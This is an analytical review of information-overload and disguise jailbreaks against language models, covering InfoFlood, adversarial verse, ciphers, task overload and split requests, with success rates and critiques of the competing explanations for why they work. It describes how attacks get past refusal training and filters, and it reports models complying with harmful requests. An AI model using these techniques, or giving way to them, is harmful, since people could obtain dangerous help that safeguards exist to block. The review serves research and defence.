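# Information overload and other confusing inputs as jailbreaks of large language models

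## What information-overload attacks are

An information-overload attack is a type of jailbreak, an input that gets a large language model to answer a request that its safety training should have made it refuse. The attacker puts the request in a form that is hard to read, without openly telling the model to ignore its rules. The request may be buried in dense prose, placed in the middle of a very long document, paired with a demanding task, or split into pieces that the model has to put together.

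Information-overload attacks reword a request without changing its meaning. In one example, described in the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Illinois information sciences researchers develop AI safety testing methods*, researchers turned a 13-word request for help with breaking into a government database into 194 words of academic-sounding text. Yadav, Jin and colleagues (2025) named the effect "information overload" in *InfoFlood* and reported that such rewrites succeeded nearly every time against four models that are now old: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. Advait Yadav, the first author, asked whether a model will answer "because it doesn't really understand what the question means". That can't be quite right, because a model that had lost the meaning could not give a useful answer, and another model, acting as judge, gave these answers its top score for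 harm. Most of the research on these attacks is an argument about how a model can understand a request well enough to help and still not refuse it.

### How a chat model reads, and how it learns to refuse

A language model works on tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model generates text. Software cuts the input into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model passes those lists through a stack of layers and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the computation again. The model's context is all the text it has to work from at each step: the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any pasted documents and the half-written answer.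 The model receives all of this as one long sequence, with no separate channel for the user's request.

Inside the layers, a mechanism called attention carries information from one place in the context to another. For each token, the model scores how relevant every earlier token is, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes in information from the earlier tokens in those proportions. This lets the model connect a pronoun to a name three sentences back. Trained models spread the weights unevenly, and a good one can pick a single sentence out of a book. If the weights were even, each of 100 earlier tokens would get 1% and each of 10,000 would get 0.01%, but this arithmetic alone doesn't show that a long input hides anything.

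Models learn to refuse during training, which usually follows the order described by NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A developer first trains the model to predict the next token across a huge quantity of internet text, then to imitate ideal answers written by people. Next, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) pushes the chat model towards answers that the second model scores highly. If refusing a harmful request scores well, the chat model does it more often. It ends up with a learned tendency to continue some inputs with "I can't help with that" and others with an answer, rather than a list of forbidden topics to look up.

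A model learns to refuse from a far smaller set of examples than the text it learns to read from, which is close to everything people have put online. NIST's diagram of the process marks the internet text as large in quantity and low in quality, and the human-written material as small in quantity and high in quality.

Many developers add further protections around the model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) lists input filters, output filters, and monitors that check a model's reasoning before it answers. A filter is usually a separate classifier or a smaller language model trained to recognise dangerous text. An attack on a commercial product may have to get past all of these protections, while a researcher who directly attacks a downloaded open model is often testing only its refusal training.

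### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get a forbidden answer from a model, whereas a prompt injection is an attack by someone else. The attacker plants text where the model will read it, such as on a web page or in an email, and the text hijacks the model while it works for an innocent user. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in white type telling the screening software to rate the application highly.

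People use the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" inconsistently. The programmer Simon Willison, who popularised the term "prompt injection", complained in a March 2024 post, "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing", that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). He also faulted an earlier edition of the NIST report *Adversarial Machine Learning* for classifying one as a type of the other. The 2025 edition treats a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack", in which the attacker is the main user, and keeps "indirect prompt injection" for planted text. *Cognitive Overload Attack* (Upadhayay, 2024) also mixes the terms, with "prompt injection" in its subtitle even though the paper is about jailbreaks.

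The distinction between planted instructions and jailbreaks matters because a defense against one may do nothing against the other. A planted instruction is often harmless in itself, such as a request to forward an email, and is wrong only because of who wrote it. A model that could perfectly separate its user's words from everyone else's would be safe from planted instructions but no safer from jailbreaks, because in a jailbreak the harmful request comes from the user.

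### Four forms

As a harmless example, suppose a developer has trained a model never to reveal the murderer in a certain detective novel, and a reader wants to know who it is.

The reader might ask the same question in dense wording, using several long sentences and the vocabulary of literary theory to ask which figure's concealed agency resolves the narrative's founding absence. A patient person could translate it back. InfoFlood is the best-known attack that uses dense wording.

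An attacker can leave a question plainly worded and surround it with long text, such as two hundred pages of railway timetables. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) calls this context saturation and describes it as pushing the model towards the limit of the text it can take in. Some attackers pad the question with sample conversations in which an assistant complies with every request, which also gives the model a pattern to continue.

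To overload the model with a demanding task, the reader asks it to work through a hard logic puzzle before naming the murderer. *Harnessing Task Overload for Scalable Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024) reports that heavier tasks barely changed how well the models of that year followed harmless instructions, but the attack's success rate varied a great deal with the load.

Finally, the reader can scatter the request across a long file so that no single note contains the question. One note mentions the novel, another mentions an unnamed culprit, a third mentions wanting a name, and the closing message asks the model only to combine the notes and respond. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* with 100 harmful requests, each cut into two to four fragments and placed in contexts of up to 64,000 tokens. They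 measured a safety ratio, the share of cases in which the answer did not fulfil the harmful request. Across 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the ratio averaged 95% or higher when the whole request appeared explicitly in the context, and between 40% and 60% when the model had to assemble it.

Real attacks mix these forms. Fu and colleagues' fragments often sit in long text, and an InfoFlood rewrite is both long and dense. Some researchers also classify the forms differently. Giarrusso and colleagues, who based their classification partly on 1,364 conversations in which students attacked a small Italian model, group distractor tasks, split requests and context saturation as "cognitive overload" (a label that Nan Xu and colleagues had already given to a set of jailbreaks in 2023). They put rewording in a different family, with ciphers and misspellings, so they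 count dense wording as a disguise and only the other forms as overload. Whether this division is right depends on why the attacks work, which can't be determined from how the input looks.

### Verse, ciphers and other disguises

Like the four forms, several closely related jailbreaks preserve the meaning of a request without openly telling the model to drop its rules. But they don't overload the model; a request in Morse code, for example, can be very short.

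Verse is the most striking case. For *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each containing a harmful request, and sent them to 25 models from nine companies, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. On average, 62% of the attempts got an unsafe answer. The published paper replaces the real poems with a stanza about a baker's secret oven that ends by asking how to make a layered cake. The 62% rate may partly reflect which poems the researchers chose, so their second test is more informative. They had a language model turn 1,200 requests from a standard safety test into verse by a fixed procedure, without tuning individual poems. About 43% of those attempts succeeded, well above the rate for the same requests in prose.

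Ciphers, encodings and less common languages work similarly, and NIST groups them together as inputs that a model can understand but that its safety training probably did not include. Changing the tense of a request can also be enough. In the detective novel example, the reader would ask how people *found out* who the murderer was. Yadav and colleagues cite earlier work in which moving harmful requests into the past tense raised success rates considerably, and they used this technique in their own attack.

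Particular jailbreak methods quickly become less effective. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) listed methods such as ciphers, rare languages and requests nested inside another task. It judged that leading systems already resisted most of them, though people kept finding new ones. A year later, users could still get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, BISI's summary of the next edition.

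### What the attacker has, and what is at stake

Nearly all of this research assumes the attacker has what NIST calls query access, the ability to send text to a model and read the reply, which any customer has. Bisconti and colleagues allow the attacker one message per request, with default settings and no second try. InfoFlood uses a second language model to write the prompt, examine the reply if the attack fails, and rewrite and resend the prompt until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. Success rates from the two set-ups are therefore not comparable.

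For an attacker who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, retraining the model until it stops refusing is easier than overloading it. Information-overload attacks therefore matter most for models that companies run on their own servers, which are generally the most capable.

The worry with those models is that they could help with chemical, biological and computer attacks. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, by automatically combining known techniques of every kind. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $24 in the cyber domain. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, though one may still exist, and put the likely cost of finding one above $14,000. The UK's AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that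 it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, although its experts needed more and more time for some of them. Haohan Wang, one of the researchers behind InfoFlood, thinks the field focuses too much on bombs and too little on what people are more likely to ask a chatbot about, such as suicide or manipulating a partner.

So far there is little sign that criminals need elaborate jailbreaks. In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, published its findings from logs that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. It found no sophisticated encoding. Most hackers simply claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Some split a risky job across several sessions and files, which is the scattered form in practice. One hacker gave up on a model that refused and moved to an uncensored one. The sample includes only hackers who exposed their own logs, so it may not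 represent more careful ones. Still, while a bare claim of permission works, hackers have little reason to write 194 words of academic prose. Developers also can't just make models refuse more. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that models are "in a tough spot", because people who look for security holes for a living ask for the same things.

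### Three explanations

One explanation for why these attacks work is mismatched generalisation. A model can process many more kinds of input than its safety training covered, so a harmful request in unfamiliar wording falls outside what it was trained to refuse. A second explanation is that long or demanding input weakens refusal. Upadhayay argues, by analogy with human thinking, that safety and the task compete for limited capacity. Another possibility is that harmless text dilutes the internal signal behind a refusal. The third explanation, which Fu and colleagues favour for scattered requests, is that the model correctly identifies what the user wants but fails to judge whether it should help.

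All three explanations can be partly true. Verse may succeed for one reason and a buried question for another, and a single attack can exploit several weaknesses. The 194-word rewrite is stranger than the original, is fifteen times as long, and makes the model work out what the user wants, so any of the three could explain its success.

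## The view that safety training misses harm in unfamiliar wording

The first explanation is that a model learns to refuse requests that resemble the harmful ones in its safety training, but it can understand many requests that don't resemble them. Suppose the developer of the model that must never name the murderer trained it on a thousand questions, most of them short and plain, with "murderer", "killer" or "who did it" in the sentence. The model could handle all thousand correctly by learning either a broad rule against giving away the ending or a narrow rule about those words in that kind of sentence. Training would reward both rules equally. Only a question with different wording, such as one about "concealed agency", would show which rule the model had learned, and the developer may never have thought to ask one.

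If this view is right, the model understands the question, contrary to Advait Yadav's suggestion. A short, easy request in an unfamiliar style should also get past safety training about as well as 194 words of academic prose.

### Two ways for safety training to fail

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train models. They called one "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can make those aims conflict. For example, the attacker may ask the model to begin with a cheerful opening that a refusal would almost never follow. Once the model has followed that harmless instruction, the most likely continuation is an answer. On GPT-4, this attack got answers to 22% of harmful requests, compared with 6% when the researchers replaced the opening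 with a simple greeting.

The other weakness is mismatched generalisation, where safety training doesn't cover everything a model can do. The main example in *Jailbroken* is Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. GPT-4 had apparently learned Base64 from internet text, but its safety training probably contained no harmful requests in Base64.

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on 32 requests drawn from the developers' own safety tests, and labelled the answers by hand. When they sent the requests plainly, GPT-4 answered one and Claude none. In Base64, GPT-4 answered 34% and Claude 38%. With each of three popular role-play attacks, GPT-4 answered at least half of the requests, but Claude answered at most 9%. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude specifically against harmful role play, and Claude refused even a harmless request in the same wrapper.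 Claude therefore refused the disguise that its training had covered but answered requests in others that it probably hadn't, as the theory predicts.

In the Base64 attack that scored 34% and 38%, however, the attacker also asked for the answer in Base64. Encoding only the request lowered the rates to 9% and 0%. The attack's success therefore depended largely on the answer taking an unfamiliar form too, perhaps because a model writing ordinary English can still produce an ordinary refusal.

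Wei and colleagues also classified an attack that puts the harmful request among a string of unrelated ones as mismatched generalisation. It succeeded 44% of the time on GPT-4 and 47% on Claude. Proponents of the overload explanation would claim the same result as evidence for their view. Wei and colleagues described their confirmation as indirect because they had no access to either model's training data. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two failure modes a "prominent hypothesis" and the reasons for failure "insufficiently understood".

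Researchers can test this hypothesis by combining disguises. A model that resists each of several techniques on its own might still fail against a mixture of them, because the mixture is less like anything in the safety training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) takes this approach, and Wei and colleagues had already found that their best mixture succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-4 and 81% of requests to Claude. But besides using Base64, that mixture dictated how the response should begin and banned the usual wording of refusals. It drew on competing objectives as much as on unfamiliarity, so its success is weak evidence about either one alone.

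### What InfoFlood achieved

Yadav and colleagues attribute InfoFlood's success to overload, but much of their evidence fits mismatched generalisation at least as well. The attack repeatedly rewrites and resends a prompt. GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counts as success. If an attempt fails, another step diagnoses whether the target refused, wrote about the task instead of doing it, or answered a watered-down version of the request. The attack then lightly revises the prompt and tries again. Most of the gains came in the first few rounds, and the success rate levelled off after about ten.

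Yadav and colleagues ran the attack on three sets of harmful requests: a refined 50-request version of AdvBench, JailbreakBench, and 200 requests sampled from JailbreakHub, a collection gathered by other researchers from sites such as Reddit and Discord. They compared it with five earlier attacks. One used a second model to improve the prompt, one relied on persuasion, one gave the target examples of compliance, and two searched for strings of tokens that make a model answer. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, first for InfoFlood and then for the best of the five earlier attacks.

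| Requests | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 100 / 100 | 96 / 56 | 100 / 94 | 86 / 72 |
| JailbreakBench | 96 / 93 | 86 / 68 | 96 / 81 | 75 / 69.5 |
| JailbreakHub | 69.5 / 72 | 63 / 51.5 | 79 / 75.5 | 66 / 59 |

InfoFlood's near-perfect success rates come from AdvBench and, on two models, JailbreakBench. On JailbreakHub, it failed on between a fifth and more than a third of the requests. The strongest rival in all twelve comparisons was Simple Adaptive Attacks, which joins a fixed template to a string of tokens tuned by trial and error. That attack uses no dense academic prose, yet in seven of the comparisons it came within seven percentage points of InfoFlood or beat it. Only on GPT-4o did InfoFlood lead by more than ten points on every benchmark. These models evidently had several weaknesses, and dense prose was one way to exploit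 them.

The comparison also has no row for the plain requests, so readers can't tell how much the rewriting added. Wei and colleagues had included that control two years earlier.

### Hidden harm or shared style?

To find out why the rewrites worked, Yadav and colleagues gave 50 plain harmful requests, 50 InfoFlood rewrites and 50 safe requests to Llama 3.1 8B, and recorded the numbers in the model's last layer for each one. They compared these lists of numbers as vectors, using cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. On average, the rewrites were 0.20 from the safe requests and 0.56 from the plain harmful ones. Yadav and colleagues concluded that InfoFlood "effectively cleans the adversarial intent" from the model's internal representation of the request.

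That would strongly support the view that the model misses the harm if the distance measures harm, but it may mostly measure style. The safe requests lay 0.59 from the plain harmful ones, almost exactly as far as the rewrites did. If style explains this, the plain harmful requests are far from the others because they are one-line commands, and the rewrites are close to whatever resembles them in length and tone. Yadav and colleagues don't describe how they wrote or chose the safe requests. If those were long and polite, style alone could account for the result.

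Measuring at the last layer raises another doubt, because the model uses the numbers there to pick its next token. After a plain harmful request, it is about to write something like "I can't". After a safe request or a successful rewrite, it is about to begin an answer. If the measurements came from the end of the prompt, the closeness of the rewrites to the safe requests may partly just reflect that the attack worked.

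Even real closeness wouldn't prove that the model could no longer detect the harm. A cosine distance combines thousands of numbers into one, and a few of them could still mark a request as harmful while the rest track its style. (Research on the refusal direction looks for this kind of marker.) The experiment needs a fourth group as a control, made up of harmless requests rewritten by the same procedure. If the model's numbers for harmless and harmful rewrites were indistinguishable, the harm would be hidden from the model, but if some direction separated them, the model would be detecting the harm and failing to act on it.

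A later experiment on verse shows that style can dominate such measurements. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) ran 1,197 harmful prose requests and 1,200 verse versions through Qwen3-14B, an open model. They recorded how much attention the model paid to different kinds of words in the prompt while it wrote the first 50 tokens of each answer, and summarized each case in 72 numbers. A simple classifier could use these numbers to tell verse from prose almost perfectly, but it did much worse at predicting, within either form, whether the answer would be safe.

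Sorokoletova and colleagues infer that the model has no trouble recognising poetry and that its handling of poetic style is largely independent of its detection of harm. The first claim follows from the data, but the second goes beyond them. Every request in the set was harmful, and a classifier can't learn what the model does when it detects harm without harmless requests for comparison.

### Does "overload" describe InfoFlood?

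InfoFlood succeeded most often when its rewrites were about 190 to 270 words long, and less often when they were longer. If the attack simply works by overload, more load should mean more success, at least until the model can no longer follow the request. The drop for longer rewrites could mark that point, but the finding is weak evidence for or against overload. The rewriting model was told to write at least 180 words, so shorter texts were mostly ones where it had failed to follow instructions. Revision tends to add text, so if the count includes revised versions, the longest may come from requests that had already failed several times.

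There are better signs that dense wording sometimes makes a model miss the point of a request. Two of the three common failures in InfoFlood's diagnosis step are writing about the task instead of doing it and answering a diluted version of it. Both are what one would expect if the model had only half understood the request, although they come from cases in which the attack failed.

If a prompt really overloads a model, it should make the model's answers worse as well as weaken its refusals. *JailNewsBench* (2026), which tests whether models will write fake news under five types of jailbreak, found a similar pattern. Flooding the model with excess context succeeded fairly often, but the resulting articles scored lower for harm, which suggests that the model was confused and wrote less coherently. InfoFlood's results can't show whether its typical answers are also worse, because its loop discards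 every answer that scores below 10 and tries again.

The larger problem is that InfoFlood changes many things at once. It makes a request longer and denser, but also shifts the tense, presents the request as scholarship, adds invented citations and sets ethical questions aside as out of scope. Some of these changes have nothing to do with density. Changing the tense works as a jailbreak on its own, and claiming a scholarly purpose is a standard way to set a model's helpfulness against its safety training, a conflict known as competing objectives. An ablation, which removes one ingredient at a time, would show which changes matter, but Yadav and colleagues report none in the main text or the appendix.

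Testing three extra versions of each request would help show whether dense wording makes the attack work. One would keep the framing, tense and vocabulary of the rewrite but use short, simple sentences. Another would be dense but have no scholarly framing, and a third would be the plain request padded with harmless text to the same length. If the simple-sentence version had a high success rate with the same number of tries, that would mean density contributed little. Until someone runs that comparison on InfoFlood, information overload is not an established cause of the attack's success.

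### Changing one feature at a time

In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Prompts Disguised as Scientific Language*, Ge, Kirtane and colleagues (2025) ran something close to the simple-sentence test on a different attack. They gave models a summary of research that supposedly showed the benefits of stereotypes, then asked for a biased reply to a neutral remark. GPT-4 scored the replies for bias from 0 to 4. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B scored 0 when asked directly, and two standard role-play attacks barely raised their scores. With the scientific summary, they averaged 1.71 and 2.31, and Gemini reached 3.26. The researchers could not test the attack on Claude and o1 because neither would produce the summary it required.

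Ge and colleagues then varied the summary. Removing author or journal names lowered GPT-4o's bias scores, while rewriting the summary so that a schoolchild could follow it raised them slightly. If difficult prose disabled the model's caution, the simpler version should have lowered the scores. Ge and colleagues suggest that difficult text is simply less persuasive. None of the changes made much difference on GPT-4o-mini, which was easier to jailbreak. The test covered biased remarks rather than dangerous instructions, and used two models that are now old, but it is the most direct evidence here on whether density helps, and it suggests that it doesn't. It doesn't clearly favour mismatched generalisation either, because responding to the authority of a famous name has more to do with persuasion than with unfamiliar style.

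Verse is better evidence for the view. Bisconti and colleagues found that their machine-written poems succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 8% for the same requests in prose. The poems changed more than rhythm and line breaks, though, and the study didn't try to identify which change mattered.

Sorokoletova and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the first, took up that question with Qwen3-14B, on which verse had raised the success rate from 10% to 47%. They took 30 pairs of prose and verse requests and added or removed one poetic device at a time, such as rhyme, metre or alliteration. On average, each change flipped the outcome in about 16% of cases. Removing rhyme turned 5 of the 30 poems into refusals, and adding rhyme to prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into harmful answers. On inspection, the cause in those seven was milder wording rather than rhyme, because the researchers had replaced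 words that typically set off a refusal with milder synonyms to make the lines rhyme.

They then tested vocabulary directly by putting the explicit harmful terms back into the poems and taking them out of the prose. These changes altered the outcomes consistently, while swapping in moderately neutral terms did not. This is the clearest sign in any of these experiments that a model had learned to refuse wording typical of harmful requests, because the results changed with the explicit terms while the meaning stayed roughly the same. The sample is small and covers one mid-sized model. The poems in the full set were also 3.3 times as long as the prose, so length may have contributed to the overall effect of verse, but swapping single words hardly changes length.

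Changing the tone of a request adds even less difficulty. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) rewrote 512 harmful requests in eleven tones, including fearful, curious, polite and threatening, and sent them to 16 models, among them Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini and Grok 4. They reported that success rates rose by as much as 57 points, with fearful, curious and compassionate tones working best and hostile ones worst.

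That figure overstates the effect of changing the tone. Panda and Rai's breakdown by tone gives averages of only 2% to 14%, some of them lower than the average for the plain requests. The larger numbers make sense only if Panda and Rai counted a request as broken when any of the eleven tones worked, which compares eleven tries per request with one try at the plain version.

Panda and Rai also had GPT-4.1 rewrite the emotional requests in a neutral style, and success fell sharply. On one of the three request sets, the success rate against Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 73% to 15%. Tone can't explain the whole drop, because the original requests, which had no added tone, had succeeded 60% of the time. GPT-4.1 must have removed something else too, quite possibly part of the harm. The study shows that an easy change of style can sometimes get past a refusal, but its numbers are weak evidence of how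 often.

### Abilities that arrive before the training

If a jailbreak exploits an ability that safety training hasn't reached, a model without that ability should be immune. Wei and colleagues saw this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which couldn't read Base64. The Base64 attack got a harmful answer from it 3% of the time and an unclear one 91% of the time. GPT-4 could read Base64, so it was vulnerable to the attack. Wei and colleagues predicted that more capable models would keep acquiring weaknesses of this kind. For example, GPT-4 couldn't reliably follow ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places, but they thought GPT-5 might.

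Results published three years later support the prediction. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) taught models a cipher that swaps pairs of letters, using only instructions and harmless examples in the prompt, and then sent harmful requests in it. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 produced gibberish or vague fragments. Claude Sonnet 4 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash could write in the cipher, and each gave harmful answers in all five tries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five, though with little detail and often without finishing. GPT 5.5 could also write in the cipher but mostly used it to refuse. It gave harmful answers in one of five tries, or in all five when the attacker also used a known method of leading up to the request over several messages. These results show that the attack can work,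 but five tries per model are too few to estimate how often it would.

Rivasseau attributes the jailbreak to both unfamiliarity and overload. The models refused when only a few letters were swapped but complied past a certain number of swaps. He thinks the unfamiliar task becomes so hard at that point that safety training fails while the model still tries to be helpful. His data suggest a simpler explanation, that the swaps hide the most telling word in the request. Claude Sonnet 4 complied at seven swaps, roughly where that word became unrecognisable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied at three when he chose them to disguise the word, though three swaps should have been too easy if difficulty were the cause. Gemini 3 Flash needed ten for a perfect score, so the disguised word may not be the full explanation, but it matches what Sorokoletova and colleagues found when they moved explicit terms in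 and out of verse.

The attack worked only with reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, the models first translated the cipher into plain English. The view predicts that this would stop the attack, because translation puts the request back into the form that safety training covered. An overload theorist could reply that reasoning gives the model more room to work in. Under either explanation, this form of the weakness may be short-lived, because Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, returns an error if a user tries to turn reasoning off.

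Bisconti and colleagues found a similar link between ability and vulnerability when requests were written as poems. On their 20 hand-written poems, GPT-5 nano gave no unsafe answers, while GPT-5 mini gave them 5% of the time and GPT-5 10%. For Gemini 2.5, the rate rose from 75% for the smallest version to 100% for the largest. They suggest that small models may fail to decode the metaphors. But the pattern mostly disappeared in a larger test of 1,200 machine-written poems. The three Gemini models were within two percentage points of one another, and the small Qwen3-32B gave unsafe answers more often (69%) than the flagship Qwen3-Max (55%).

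The model's developer mattered far more than its size. Verse added 62 percentage points to the average attack success rate for DeepSeek's models, 7 for OpenAI's and 3 for Anthropic's, and attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded slightly less often in verse than in prose. Evidently a model can read poetry well and still refuse harmful requests. Wei and colleagues argued that safety measures need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they called "safety-capability parity". The same reasoning applies to protections outside the model, since a filter that can't read a cipher can't block a request written in it.

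### Dense images and the trouble with "unfamiliar"

The most direct challenge to this view comes from attacks on models that read images as well as text. In *Overloading Large Vision-Language Models for Jailbreaking*, Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2026) say that earlier image attacks disguised harm in unfamiliar forms, whereas theirs forces the model to do a great deal of processing before it can refuse. The attack fills an image with harmful content and written instructions that refer to one another, then repeats the arrangement at smaller and smaller sizes. It succeeded 88.6% of the time on average across five open models, including Qwen3-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision, and 84.0% across GPT-4.1 mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best of three rival attacks, which scatters pieces of the request among distracting images, averaged about 63% and 56% respectively.

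Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of overload inside the models by comparing simple harmful prompts with complex ones that moved the harmful words into the picture. The models refused the complex prompts less often, and when they did refuse, their choice of first word was less certain. Blocking the flow of information from the written part of the picture to the text weakened refusals of complex prompts more than refusals of simple ones, so the models were relying more on combining picture and text. These results are consistent with overload, but an unfamiliar kind of input could by itself make a model's response less certain.

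Unlike Yadav and colleagues, they ran an ablation, but it doesn't help their case much. Removing the repeated layout, which makes the image dense, lowered success by only 1 to 5 percentage points on the five open models. Without it, Qwen3-VL still gave harmful answers 69% of the time, down from 74%. The full attack combines two versions of each request, one of them without the repeated layout, and that version may have made up for some of the loss. Even so, most of the success seems to come from other ingredients, including rules about role play and answer format, which are familiar ways of setting a model's objectives against each other.

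Zhang and colleagues contrast overload with unfamiliar disguise, but their images are surely unfamiliar too, since it is hard to believe that any developer's safety training contained many like them. Mismatched generalisation can easily explain the result. That is a strength of the view but also a weakness, because companies rarely publish their safety data and researchers tend to call a style unfamiliar after it has worked. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted harmful requests in verse, while DeepSeek's models didn't. Perhaps Anthropic trained its model on harmful poems, or perhaps it trained on prose in a way that carried over to poems. The first explanation would fit the view, while the second would mean that a model can learn to refuse harmful requests in styles missing from its training data.

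An open model with documented safety data would allow a fair test. Researchers could include some styles in its safety training and leave others out, with easy and difficult styles in both groups. If the view is right, the model should fail on the styles they left out, even the easy ones. If overload is the cause, it should fail on the difficult styles, including those it trained on.

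## The view that long or demanding input weakens refusal

According to the second explanation, safety training can cover a request and still fail because other material in the input interferes with the safety check. In the detective novel example, even if the developer had trained the model on questions about "concealed agency", the reader could still get the murderer's name by surrounding the question with enough railway timetables, or by making the model solve a hard enough puzzle first.

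Proponents first attributed the weakened refusal to a shortage of working memory, by analogy with people, and later to a shortage of computing resources. The most recent explanation is that the model's attention shifts away from the harmful request, which weakens the refusal signal.

### Cognitive overload

The psychologist John Sweller developed cognitive load theory in the 1980s to explain why complicated material hampers learning. People can hold only a little information in working memory at once, and they make mistakes when a task demands more. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied the theory to language models in *Cognitive Overload* and tried three kinds of attack. They asked harmful questions in languages other than English, replaced sensitive words with milder ones, and had models reason backwards from a fictional court case in which the accused went free.

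The court case raised the attack success rate on 520 harmful requests from 0% to 88.3% against an early 2023 version of ChatGPT. The rate rose from 0.2% to 43.5% on Llama 2 13B, but only to 5% on the smaller Llama 2 7B. Xu and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase, such as "I am sorry", as a success. An answer that listed lawful reasons for an acquittal would therefore count as a jailbreak, so 88.3% may be too high.

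Xu and colleagues never measured load, and unfamiliar wording is a better explanation for many of their results. In one test, they switched languages halfway through a short conversation. Models were easier to jailbreak when the conversation opened in English and the harmful question came in another language. When the order was reversed, the models mostly refused. Both orders involve a switch, so the burden of switching can't explain the difference. In the test of milder words, replacing the most sensitive word made jailbreaking easier, but plain paraphrasing didn't generally help. Xu and colleagues suspected that some models detect harm "mainly through surface-level word features".

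Upadhayay went further in 2024 by varying the load. The attack disguised a question with meaningless tags and made the model do a series of tasks, such as writing out numbers in words, before answering. These tasks made models perform worse on harmless questions. As the load increased, the models' code for drawing an owl produced cruder pictures and eventually failed to run, and their scores on 100 ordinary questions fell.

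The attack succeeded on between 75% and nearly 100% of 232 harmful questions, depending on the model. Successes were added up across load levels, and only questions that had failed at one level were tried at the next. The total therefore could never fall as load increased, although Upadhayay presents it as success rising with load. Claude 3 Opus answered 213 of the 232 questions at the lowest level, so overload can explain little of the attack's success on that model.

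A second set of 100 questions gave results closer to the prediction. GPT-4 answered none at the two lowest levels and 42 at the third. But at the lowest level, GPT-4 had answered 115 of the 232 questions in the first set, so something besides the added tasks must have mattered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted all the original combinations, and the attack's success rate reached 53% only after Upadhayay found new tasks by trial and error. This suggests the kind of task matters as well as the amount of work. Upadhayay also attributes part of the effect to mismatched generalisation.

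### Task overload

*Harnessing Task Overload for Scalable Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models*, from the same month as Upadhayay's paper, makes the boldest version of the claim. It argues that safety checks need computing resources, which an attacker can occupy with another task. The researchers had the model decode nonsense strings with a lookup table before dealing with the harmful instruction. They could make the decoding harder by enlarging the table, lengthening the strings or adding more lookups.

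On 100 harmful requests, the attack raised the success rate against Llama 3 8B from 1% to 64%, with Llama 3 70B as judge. It raised Vicuna 7B's rate from 8% to 78%. It failed almost completely against Llama 2 7B.

If load causes the jailbreaks, they should succeed more often as the task gets harder. Enlarging the table produced no steady trend in success, but it also had little effect on how accurately the models decoded the strings. Adding lookups made decoding much less accurate and jailbreaks more frequent. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family also needed more lookups. Refusal failed completely in the 3-billion-parameter version at two lookups, while the 32-billion version was most vulnerable at four. The lookup results are the best signs in the early papers that demand itself matters.

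However, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on harmless instructions rose as the table grew and the lookups multiplied, which is evidence against a general shortage of resources. The researchers concluded that safety checks are more sensitive to a lack of resources than ordinary tasks are. That could be true, but a simpler possible explanation is that the lookups put the model into a routine of carrying out instructions, and that a longer routine is harder to break. A long series of very easy lookups would help distinguish the two explanations, because it would establish the same routine with little load.

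### What can run short

A hard puzzle can't literally use up a model's computing resources. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes how every token passes through the same stack of layers. The model therefore performs roughly the same arithmetic on a token in a logic puzzle as on one in a nursery rhyme. A longer context adds some work, since the model has to relate each new token to more earlier ones, but the computer does that extra work rather than drawing on a fixed budget.

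The order of the text also matters. The model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so a puzzle that comes after a harmful request can't change how the model processed the request. It can change only how much the model uses the result when processing later tokens.

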